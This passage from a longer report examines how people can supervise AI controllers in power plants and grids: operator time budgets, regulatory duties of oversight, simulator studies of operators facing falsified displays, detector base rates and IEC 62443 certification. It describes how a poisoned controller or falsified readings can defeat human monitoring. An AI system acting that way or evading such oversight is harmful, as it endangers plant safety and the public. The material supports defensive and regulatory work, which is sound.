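People can also seek out information the model doesn't have. An operator who doubts a temperature reading can send a colleague to look at the pipe. CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to train staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This helps only if the sources are separate. If an attacker has falsified readings that feed both the controller and the control-room screen, the operator has no better information than the model and may confirm its mistake. The human advantage may also shrink over time, because engineers can give the model some of the information people have, as DeepThermal's operators did when they entered the coal's chemistry.

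CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm. That doesn't settle who should watch the controller, or whether anyone should. An engineer is accountable for a relay's settings, for example, although nobody approves each trip. Making a night-shift operator responsible for commands that the operator has ten seconds to judge and no means of checking assigns blame without making the plant safer. Accountability requires a named person with the authority to stop the controller, and records that let investigators reconstruct events. CISA recommends logging an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines.

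Operators need manual skill because automation sometimes stops, as it did at some water utilities during this year's attacks. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. But watching a controller gives operators little practice at running a boiler. In advisory mode they still move the controls themselves, while in closed-loop mode they might not do so for months. Simulator drills or scheduled shifts under manual control would preserve the skill better, so the need for manual skill is a stronger argument for regular practice than for constant supervision.

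The premises are therefore good reasons to have a person with separate information, real authority and recent practice. They don't establish how closely that person has to follow the controller.

### Three ways to supervise

Suppose a learned controller calculates that the steam setpoint should fall from 540 °C to 535 °C. A plant can involve a person in three ways.

In advisory mode, the controller's proposed actions appear on a screen, and nothing changes until a human operator accepts them. Grid operators describe their own plans in similar terms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time.

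An operator who is watching and able to intervene sees the setpoint change as it happens. The operator can reverse the change or hand the boiler to the fallback controller, but only after the command has gone out.

Someone who sets limits in advance might let the controller choose any setpoint from 530 to 545 °C and move it by no more than one degree a minute. The move to 535 °C is within those limits, so it goes ahead without anyone looking at it. Closed-loop mode includes both watching the controller and setting its limits in advance.

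| | Approving each action | Watching with power to intervene | Setting limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | The proposed value, the present value and ideally the reason for the change | Live readings, the controller's commands and alarms | A summary of recent behaviour, and an alert when the controller reaches a limit |
| What the operator can stop | Any single action before it happens | An action already under way, and those that would follow | Whole classes of action beforehand, and the controller itself at any time |
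| What the operator must do | Judge every proposal before it goes out of date | Notice trouble, work out what is wrong and take over in time | Choose the limits, review the record, and decide when to withdraw or restore authority |

The modes also differ in what happens when the operator is distracted. If a plant requires approval, the boiler stays as it is until the operator responds. If the operator is only watching, the controller's command goes ahead. Which outcome is safer depends on the situation. Leaving the steam at 540 °C does no harm, but an overloaded line may trip if the operator doesn't respond to a proposal to relieve it.

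A plant can combine the modes. For example, it could let the controller make small changes within limits, require approval for large ones, and have an operator watch the unit as a whole.

### The time budget

An operator can prevent damage only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action ≤ time before damage

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis means working out what. Action includes the time the equipment takes to respond.

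Suppose a poisoned model slowly raises the steam setpoint, so that the temperature climbs by 0.5 °C a minute. If an alarm sounds at 550 °C and the limit is 565 °C, the operator has 15 / 0.5 = 30 minutes to intervene.

In the fast case, suppose an attacker switches a large group of batteries from discharging to charging, and the frequency of a 50-hertz grid falls by 0.5 hertz a second. In Britain, relays start disconnecting customers below 48.8 hertz, which leaves (50 − 48.8) / 0.5 = 2.4 seconds to respond. The operator's times in the table are illustrative guesses, and probably underestimate how long an operator would need in the fast case.

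| Step | Boiler | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | 2 seconds |
| Diagnosis | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Decision | 3 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Action and response | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Total needed | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Time before damage | 30 minutes | 2.4 seconds |

The boiler operator has 13 minutes to spare, enough to phone a colleague or check another thermometer. The grid operator needs eight times as long as the time available. Governors and other automatic responses would slow the fall in frequency, but even a tenfold slowdown would leave the grid operator only four seconds to spare.

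If steam in the same boiler warms by 3 °C a minute, the operator has 5 minutes after the alarm but needs 17. Diagnosis takes most of that time, so operators could instead hand over to the fallback controller as soon as the alarm sounds, which takes 4 minutes, and look for the cause afterwards. But if the right response is the same whatever the cause, software can carry it out sooner than a person can, as the decision module in the Simplex architecture does. A person adds most when the right response depends on the cause and there is time to find it.

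### The case against constant supervision

Opponents of continuous supervision can start with the fast column of that table, because some events are over before anyone in a control room could respond. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) quotes NERC on large customers whose demand drops or oscillates within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". NERC was describing data centres and similar loads, but a learned controller that moved as much power as quickly would leave operators equally little time to respond.

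The next objection is that constant approval removes much of the reason for automating. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If an operator needs two minutes to judge each one, reviewing them takes 9.6 hours a day. A valve controller that acts every second makes 86,400 decisions a day. The burden is lighter for controllers that seldom propose a change, such as the grid agents that do nothing until a line is close to its capacity.

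Delay can also make a good proposal worse. If an operator takes several minutes to approve each step of the Utah optimizer's plan for a load change, the boiler will already be at a different load from the one the step was meant for, and the plant will lose most of the benefit.

Operators make errors too, and they can err by rejecting a good command as well as by accepting a bad one. Suppose one command in 1,000 is bad, and an operator catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 commands:

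- 100 are bad, and the operator stops 90 of them
- 99,900 are good, and the operator rejects 999 of them

The operator makes about 11 mistaken rejections for every correct one. CISA advises plants to make this kind of comparison by weighing an AI system's false positives against the base rate of true ones, although its advice concerns the system's own alarms. Under these assumptions, requiring the operator's approval is worthwhile only if letting a bad command through does more than 11 times the harm of rejecting a good one.

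That condition is easy to meet for a boiler's efficiency settings, because rejecting a good setting wastes a little coal, while accepting a very bad one might damage a pipe. It is harder to meet on a grid in trouble, where rejecting the right switching action could lead to a blackout. The case for having a person approve each action is therefore strongest when the action is slow and optional, and weakens as the situation becomes more urgent. The numbers here are invented, and the conclusion for a real plant depends on how often its operators catch errors.

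An attacker could also exploit the human supervisors. In one hypothetical case, an attacker triggers so many false alarms at a military reactor that the operators must reduce power.

### Setting limits and withdrawing authority

Supporters of supervision can accept most of this and reply that a person can control an action without having to approve it. People choose a relay's settings months before a fault, so their judgement determines what it does in the milliseconds after one. Engineers can likewise set limits on a learned controller in advance, and the operator on shift can take control from it when it behaves oddly.

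The time budget even shows how tight some limits should be. The boiler operator needs 17 minutes and has 15 °C between the alarm and the limit, so the steam must not warm faster than

15 / 17 ≈ 0.88 °C a minute

Software outside the model can limit setpoint changes to a rate that gives the operator time to respond to any bad setpoint the model sends. This limit also slows the controller when a quick change would be right, and it does nothing about problems that start elsewhere, such as a stuck spray valve.

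Regulators are treating fast data-centre loads in a similar way. POWER reports that in July FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory reliability standards for these loads by 31 December 2026. Nobody can respond while the load is dropping, so the standards have to set rules in advance for how data centres connect and behave.

The reply is a good one, but supporters who use it are defending continuous human responsibility, with a person able to intervene where time allows, rather than continuous human control. Limits cover only what people thought of when they wrote them, and the first premise was that nobody can think of everything. In a slow process, an operator can make up for this by withdrawing authority after the fact. In a fast one, an unforeseen failure within the limits will run its course, and the outcome depends on the protection system and how much the grid can absorb.

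That weaker position still excludes a controller that an operator can't switch off without calling the vendor, or one whose fallback nobody has tested. It also seems to require limits on how much power a single controller can move within a few seconds, because no supervisor could correct a large mistake that quickly.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and the other eight agencies take a similar position, though they don't set it out as an argument. They advise limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop because of safety and latency concerns.

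AI may be too slow for a fast process, but people are slower still, so putting a person in the loop would add to the delay. AI's latency makes more sense as a reason to leave fast loops to conventional controllers and to use AI where a person has time to take part.

The agencies also say "limit" rather than "prohibit", and they expect some systems to act directly. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or changes in the plant's state to create points at which a person can intervene. For instance, a boiler controller might run freely at steady load but need approval before it starts or stops a coal mill. The agencies don't say how many such points a plant needs. In a press release, NSA (2025), whose AI security centre co-wrote the guidance, asks for a human in the loop in critical decisions, which leaves each plant to decide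 which ones are critical.

The guidance is more specific about how to take the AI out of use when it performs badly. Plants should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum quality of output. Their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA also suggests that buyers specify the conditions for switching AI features on and off, and keep control of the switching themselves. These measures would make it practical to withdraw the AI's authority, since an operator under pressure is unlikely to improvise a bypass.

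The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. That warning doesn't cover a neural network that sets dampers from sensor readings, which is a different kind of system. For AI in general, the agencies say only that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. They encourage plants to explore software that explains a model's decisions, but consider it an open question whether the techniques are good enough for operational technology. An operator may therefore have to judge a model's proposal without a trustworthy explanation.

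All of this is voluntary. The document imposes no requirements and leaves existing legal obligations as they were.

### Legal duties of oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker can build them in, specify them for the user to carry out, or do both.

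The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

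The Act does not require a person to approve each action of a power-plant controller. It does impose a similar requirement on systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The legislators could therefore have required prior approval for other systems too, but they chose a more flexible duty.

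A stop button is less simple in a power plant than the text suggests. Stopping a boiler's controller, unlike stopping a chatbot, leaves a hot boiler to manage, and tripping the unit leaves the grid short of power. Reaching a "safe state" would therefore usually require handing control to a well-tuned fallback controller.

Whether the duty covers a controller depends on the controller's role. Annex III of the Act includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. An optimizer that only reduces fuel use might fall outside that category, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law.

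Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a boiler has a stop button, but only a trial with real operators and a simulated fault would show whether anyone presses it within the time budget. If regulators settle for checklists, plants could comply with the article even if their operators cannot oversee the controller effectively.

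US nuclear rules come closer to requiring constant human presence. Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a licensed operator to be at a power reactor's controls whenever it is running. Only licensed operators, or trainees under supervision, may manipulate the controls. The rule is much older than learned controllers and does not require the operator to approve every automatic movement. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sketched levels of autonomy, from machines that assist human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention, and expected higher levels to need closer regulatory scrutiny.

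North American grid rules also focus on who is on duty. NERC's standard PER-003 requires grid operators to staff real-time positions with NERC-certified people. TOP-001 makes transmission operators responsible for their area's reliability and requires them to ensure that a person or system assesses its real-time condition at least every 30 minutes. A controller that acts every five minutes could take six actions between assessments. Requiring a qualified person with authority covers the accountability premise well, but the rules don't specify how that person should supervise a learned controller.

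### New York's audit

Regulators can't judge the supervision of these systems without knowing where utilities use them. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that on 17 September the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file reports on their AI twice a year, starting by mid-November. Officials call this one of the first efforts of its kind in the country.

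According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the order applies to electric, gas and water utilities. They must list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. The commission's concerns include cyberattacks, misconfiguration and what it calls "functional brittleness", which presumably includes learned controllers' failures under unfamiliar conditions.

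Most of the uses that regulators and utilities have named so far do not directly control valves or breakers. They include predicting outages, inspecting equipment, analysing drone images of vegetation and answering customers. But the order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include both a combustion optimizer and the software behind a customer helpline.

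Some products, like GNOCIS Plus, can run in either advisory or closed-loop mode, so a list of products will not show how much supervision each one needs. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned the state's utility regulator for details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight, and have raised the possible use of AI in power-plant maintenance.

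Neither inquiry requires a utility to supervise its AI in any particular way. New York's commission intends to use the reports to work out what rules it needs. Meanwhile, the industry is preparing its own assessment method. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, a project with more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM and Con Edison. The project will publish an open-source toolkit and a framework that covers failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, with assessments that vary by use. If utilities adopted its autonomy levels in their filings, regulators could at least distinguish models that only recommend a damper setting from those that move the damper themselves.

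## How well operators catch a controller's errors

Human supervision is useful only if operators notice when a controller goes wrong. Researchers have rarely tested this in power-plant control rooms, and apparently never with a learned controller. In the closest experiments, researchers gave nuclear operators false readings in a simulator. Most of the other evidence comes from aviation and medicine, where the tasks are different.

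### Reactor operators with false displays

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019), two licensed operators ran a simulated pressurized water reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. One chose the procedures and read them out, and the other worked the controls. They faced two kinds of fault, each once with true displays and twice with displays that falsely showed normal values. In the first, two valves opened and let reactor coolant into a system that could not withstand its pressure. In the second, a relief valve stuck open.

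The reactor core had enough cooling in every run, but this was not entirely due to the operators. In a presentation of the same title, Adams (2019) reports that the plant's automatic systems sometimes acted before the operators did. Eye tracking showed the operators looking near the false displays, but this doesn't prove that they recognised the displays as false. They remarked that some indicators were behaving oddly, and after one scenario they joked about a cyberattack.

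The two operators spent the first day trying to diagnose the fault, then switched to following the procedures. They said they do the same in a real plant, where they leave diagnosis until the reactor is stable. The experiment found no significant effect of false displays on workload, but it was a weak test because it had only one crew, with two people instead of the usual five. The runs with true displays also came first, when the operators were still struggling to find the right panels, so the comparison probably understates any harm from the false ones.

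A pilot study at Norway's Halden laboratory had a similar outcome. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a simulated attack that raised the steam pressure and froze the pressure readings to hide the rise. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaved and saw that something was wrong, but didn't suspect an attack. Existing procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. When the researchers mentioned a possible cyberattack, the operator began to doubt other information too.

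A later Halden study, *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), tested eight operators individually in four scenarios each. The faults, such as a pump that would not start, could have been technical or malicious. The researchers warned the operators of a possible cyber incident before the last two scenarios. Three operators raised a concern about cybersecurity, four times in 32 runs and always after the warning. Operators' ratings of workload, confidence and understanding did not differ significantly with and without the warning. It may have made a few operators more suspicious, but there is no sign that it helped them understand the fault.

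Nystad also reports a tabletop exercise with five air traffic controllers, who saw increasingly strange radar data. They suspected an attack only in the last of four scenarios, which included duplicate aircraft and a message from the intruders on the radar screen.

### When the automation does more

Besides false displays, operators may face a controller that makes a bad decision from good readings. Researchers disagree about whether operators handle such failures worse when they have more automation.

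Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues analysed 18 studies and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of what was happening and worse at coping when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Few of the 18 studies involved real operators doing complex work.

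Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation reduces operators' awareness and makes them worse at handling failures. Licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator used software that could carry out more or less of a procedure for them. With more automation, the crews' awareness improved and they handled failures no worse.

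Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed, not the software, so the experiment showed how crews with working automation handle a broken valve. They also note that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved. The valve objection is the strongest here, because a poisoned controller itself gives wrong commands, and the experiment did not test whether crews would notice them.

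| Study | People | What went wrong | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 2 reactor operators | Displays falsely showed normal values | Some odd indicators; no detection rate measured |
| Nystad, pilot | Reactor operator | Pressure rose while its reading stayed frozen | Abnormal behaviour, but not an attack |
| Nystad, simulator study | 8 reactor operators | Ambiguous technical or cyber faults | 4 cyber concerns in 32 runs |
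| Nystad, tabletop exercise | 5 air traffic controllers | False radar data | An attack, but only in the last of 4 scenarios |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | Licensed reactor crews | A valve failed while the automation worked | No loss of failure performance with more automation |

None of the false-data studies in the table gives response times, so we can't use them to replace the guesses in the earlier time budget. Because the faults were deliberately ambiguous, the four concerns in 32 runs can't be treated as a detection rate.

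### Grid operators and AI assistants

Grid control rooms have only begun to use AI assistants. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first in a transmission operator's control room. The tool offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they choose one and carry it out. The operators keep full control, but they may be less likely to think of a plan that isn't on the list.

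The European project AI4REALNET has prepared the kind of experiment that is missing. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetwORK operation*, a progress report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and simulated cyberattacks. The project plans to measure operators' workload and trust, but the report gives no results from operators.

The project's assistant, AINETUS, became open source this year, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. It connects a screen for operators to a grid simulator, several learned agents and an alarm function (AI4REALNET, 2026). Researchers could use AINETUS to give operators bad advice and measure how many notice, and how quickly.

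### Why people miss errors

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause: following a wrong recommendation, and failing to act because the automation gave no warning. In a boiler control room, an operator might accept a harmful damper setting, or ignore rising steam temperatures because the model has not raised an alarm.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the first kind of error. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

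These alarming numbers don't transfer directly to a power plant. An operator can watch how the boiler responds to a new setting and change it back, whereas the radiologists had a single image. The fake product was also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a plant. The result still suggests that experience reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it.

Operators also find it hard to keep paying attention when a controller goes a long time without an error. A controller that acts every five minutes and makes one bad decision in 10,000 will make a bad one about every 35 days. An operator who works a quarter of the time will be on duty for one about every five months. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Artificial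 intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

The evidence from the grid is more limited. *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses* (2023) surveyed 20 control-room operators about inexperience, workload and fatigue. A survey like this can show what operators worry about, but not how many errors they miss when tired.

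Operators lose manual skill more slowly. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away operators' daily practice but still requires them to take over when it fails, which is when the job is hardest. The argument is convincing, but none of the power-plant experiments described here measured how quickly operators lose the skill.

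Designers of small modular reactors often cite greater automation as a reason to employ fewer operators. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), a report from the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, notes that no reliable operating data yet supports this. Fewer operators would also mean fewer people to notice an error or take over by hand.

Operators can miss an important alarm when too many go off at once. During the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The operators in the Idaho simulator relied heavily on alarms to identify faults, and were confused when the sounds didn't come from the relevant panel. A learned controller that adds its own warnings could make important alarms even easier to miss.

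### When the operator sees the same false data

Even a skilled, attentive operator can miss a controller's error if an attacker has falsified the readings on the operator's screen. Suppose the steam is at 560 °C, but an attacker has changed the reading to 540 °C. The controller therefore adds no cooling water, the operator sees the same reading and agrees, and an alarm set at 550 °C doesn't sound. Requiring the operator to approve every command would not help, because each command looks correct for steam at 540 °C.

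The operator is an independent check only if they also get evidence by another route, such as from a colleague who looks at the pipe. An attacker can also leave inconsistencies, such as a frozen reading where the real one normally fluctuates. The Halden operator noticed that the reactor was not behaving as it should. But spotting such inconsistencies takes experience of the plant, which operators may lose when a controller does most of the work.

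This can happen without an attacker. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) notes that in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. It also warns that automation can hide faults by compensating for them. For example, if a pump slowly loses pressure, a controller may open a valve further to keep the flow constant. The operator sees a normal flow until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

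### Telling an attack from a fault

Operators who notice a problem may still misjudge its cause. The U.S. Department of Energy tells grid operators that sophisticated attacks on control systems often first appear as malfunctions or maintenance problems. Help Net Security reported that hostile battery commands can look like poor tuning. A poisoned model can also look like one that has drifted.

Grid dispatchers also have little time to investigate. *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid* (2016), based on interviews and observation in control rooms, found that they could not check an incident for signs of attack during their first response. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, says that utilities might not count cyberattacks as part of required operator training. The nuclear operators Nystad interviewed in Sweden and the United States had no cyber procedures of their own and expected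 that they would first assume a technical failure.

That assumption does little harm at first if the right response is the same for a fault and an attack. In both nuclear pilots, ordinary procedures kept the plant safe without a correct diagnosis. It matters more later, because a crew that blames a faulty sensor may replace it and switch the learned controller back on while the attacker still has access. An attacker might also falsify the readings that operators use to choose a procedure, so that they follow the wrong one. Adams proposed testing this next.

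Software could help operators tell faults from cyberattacks. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines computer logs with physical measurements to do this. The logs might show, for instance, that someone logged in to a controller just before its readings changed. But attacks are so rare that even very accurate software would have trouble identifying them reliably.

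### Why most attack alarms would be false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 abnormal events, of which ten are attacks and the rest are ordinary faults. It correctly classifies 99% of each kind.

| | Attacks | Ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 10 | 9,990 |
| Attack alarms | 9.9 | 99.9 |

On average, about 110 alarms sound and only 10 are real. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector finds and *f* the share of ordinary faults that it wrongly flags, then

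share of alarms that are real = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms, or 9%, are real. If one event in 100 were an attack, half the alarms would be real, and if one in 10,000 were, only about 1% would be. For half the alarms to be real at the original rate of one in 1,000, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of ordinary faults.

The same arithmetic explains why operators seldom suspect an attack. An operator who blamed all 10,000 events on technical faults would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than the detector. That operator would recognise none of the ten attacks, but it would be unfair to call this careless.

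Investigating the 100 false alarms would take 50 hours at half an hour each, and operators may stop taking the alarm seriously. The Halden pilot suggests that false alarms can also make operators trust good information less. A crew that wrongly believes it is under attack may ignore an accurate pressure reading.

### Independent instruments

An alarm is much more informative when a second source of evidence confirms it. Suppose the crew checks each of the 110 alarms against another test that is also right 99% of the time, such as a local gauge that does not share the plant's network. If the two tests err independently, the second confirms about 9.8 of the 9.9 real attacks and mistakes only about one of the 99.9 faults for an attack. About 91% of the confirmed alarms are then real attacks, compared with 9% of all the alarms. If both tests read the same falsified data, the second adds almost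 no information.

This makes independent instruments the most promising remedy for attacks on measurements, although none of the experiments described here compared crews with and without them. Adams and colleagues note that real control rooms often have analogue displays as a backup, but they told the operators in their experiment to treat every indicator as digital. Repeating the experiment with a few separate gauges would show whether operators look at them and believe them. Someone has to walk to gauges out in the plant, so these help more with a slow boiler problem than with a fast one.

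### Showing what the automation is doing

A display can also make the automation's actions easier to follow, which researchers call transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three nuclear simulator experiments that tested this with licensed crews. The crews performed better in the first two, where the display showed what individual controllers, protections and other local automatic functions were doing. The benefit did not appear in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays.

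A learned controller that runs a whole boiler is probably closer to the automation in the third experiment, so designers shouldn't assume that a good display will solve the problem. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading design framework for such displays, mostly with military decision aids. Performance improved as predicted in only some of the tests. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on awareness were small or absent.

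An accurate explanation of a decision can also mislead an operator. For example, a model might cut the air flow because the oxygen reading was high. If an attacker has falsified that reading, an explanation based on it makes a bad command look sensible. The explanation could still help an operator who uses it to decide which readings to check.

### Training and drills

Training can help people recognise attacks, though the best recent test had only eight participants and was in aviation. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) asked experienced Swedish air traffic controllers to spot six kinds of attack, such as duplicate aircraft and false altitudes, in 25-minute simulations. Participants had a short briefing before the first measured run and watched a training video before the second. They earned 100 points for a correct answer within a minute and fewer for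 a later one, and lost 100 for a wrong answer or for none within eight minutes. The researchers weighted the points by the difficulty of each attack.

Seven of the eight controllers improved, and the average score rose from −391 to −199, but nobody reached a positive score in either run. The final score was an average per attack, and each miss subtracted at most 100 points, so scores this low suggest that the controllers also made many wrong reports. No comparison group repeated the task without the video, so practice alone may explain the improvement. The study also did not test whether the improvement lasted.

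Attempts to stop people from relying too heavily on automation have had little success so far, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a medical study. These attempts included training about the bias, exposure to automation failures and prompts to check the advice. Some people made errors even after opening the information that showed the automation was wrong. Showing an operator a warning or a second reading therefore doesn't guarantee that they will take it in.

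Drills without the AI should preserve manual skill, but they give operators no practice at noticing when the model is wrong. For that, operators need drills in which the model gives bad commands or the screen shows false data. Investigators of the August 2003 North American blackout recommended better training in recognising bad data, and a maker of grid simulators later added a way to insert such data. None of the studies described here measured how much either kind of drill improves the supervision of a learned controller.

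### Displays that show the model's limits

A model could also alert operators when conditions fall outside its training data. For example, the screen might show that the coal is wetter than any in the training records, and the operator could then return the boiler to manual control. Such alerts would let operators watch the model most closely when it is most likely to be wrong, rather than equally closely all year.

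AI4REALNET is developing uncertainty estimates for its grid agents, but CORDIS lists no test of whether these estimates help operators. Skraaning's group at Halden planned simulator experiments on hidden faults and on automatic systems that work against each other, partly to find out which aids help operators.

Such a display is better at detecting unfamiliar conditions than attacks. The attacker who falsified the steam temperature reading as 540 °C chose a value that had appeared thousands of times in the model's data, so the display would show the conditions as familiar.

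## What conventional cybersecurity certification covers

Operators and displays can both fail to detect a false reading, so plants also try to keep attackers away from the sensors, networks and controllers. A cybersecurity certificate is a statement, usually from an independent body, that a product, company or site meets a published list of security requirements. These requirements cover matters such as passwords, logs and software updates, but not how well a controller runs a boiler.

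### Who certifies what

The main security standard for operational technology is IEC 62443, a series that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops with the International Society of Automation. The IEC writes the requirements but leaves certification to independent bodies, according to its method for evaluating components, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025). Many of these bodies work under ISASecure, a scheme whose members include suppliers, plant owners and government agencies. ISASecure's *Building Secure Foundations and Strengthening Your Business Relationships through ISA/IEC 62443 Certifications* describes what each certificate covers.

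| Subject of the certificate | Parts of IEC 62443 | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| A maker's development process | 4-1 | Threat modelling, secure coding, testing, handling of vulnerabilities |
| One component, such as a controller | 4-1 and 4-2 | The component's security functions, its development records and known flaws |
| A complete control system from one supplier | 4-1 and 3-3 | The same matters for the system as a whole |
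| An operating site | 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3 | Installed equipment, policies, staff training and contractors |

Buyers can easily overestimate what one of these certificates covers. A manufacturer with a certified process can still sell uncertified products, and a certified controller can end up in a plant where an installer has attached an undocumented modem. ISASecure introduced its site scheme this year to close the second gap.

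### Zones, conduits and attackers

A plant that follows IEC 62443 first groups its equipment into zones by risk and identifies the conduits that carry communication between them. For a learned boiler controller, the controllers and valves might form one zone, and the historian and training computer another. The conduit between them would carry plant records to the second zone and new models back to the first.

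The plant then assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and sets a target security level based on the attacker it has to withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control |
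| 4 | An attacker with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation |

A component's certificate states the security level the component can support. The zone reaches that level only if the operator installs and configures everything in it properly. Old equipment that lacks a required feature can stay if the operator adds a compensating measure, such as a gateway that encrypts the equipment's traffic.

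The level consists of seven numbers, one for each group of requirements: authentication, control over what users may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. IEC gives the example of a zone rated (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), where the 1 in fourth place means that data confidentiality matters little.

That is a reasonable choice for a conventional boiler, because there is little need to keep its steam temperatures secret. It is riskier for a learned controller, because a stolen model or set of plant records helps an attacker to mislead the controller. The standard allows the operator to set the fourth number higher, but someone has to recognise the need to do so.

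### The evidence behind a component certificate

Under ISASecure's *Component Security Assurance (CSA) Certification*, an assessor audits the maker's development process, examines the records from that process for the component, checks the component's security functions, and scans it for known vulnerabilities.

A higher level mainly adds required functions. The process audit is the same at every level, and the examination of records and the scan differ only in how much known risk they allow. A level 4 certificate therefore shows that a controller has more protections than one certified at level 2, but not that anyone attacked it much harder. ISASecure's article also mentions independent penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but the scheme's description does not list it as a separate element. A buyer who cares about such testing should ask for the report.

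The IEC's 2025 method should make assessments more consistent. The assessor first evaluates the environment the component is intended for, the maker's threat model and the requirements the maker chose, then checks the evidence that the component meets those requirements. The method still cites the 2018 edition of part 4-1 and the 2019 edition of part 4-2. It does not prescribe tools for penetration testing, so one laboratory could search for weaknesses more thoroughly than another.

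The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source Linux project unrelated to NERC's CIP standards, has published a self-assessment that shows what such evidence can look like. It rates the software integrity requirement as "met" because the project's system includes a program that detects changed files, and it names a test as evidence. Users still have to configure the program's policies. If a plant forgot to include the model file, the requirement would still be rated as met, but the program would not detect changes to that file.

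### NERC's mandatory standards

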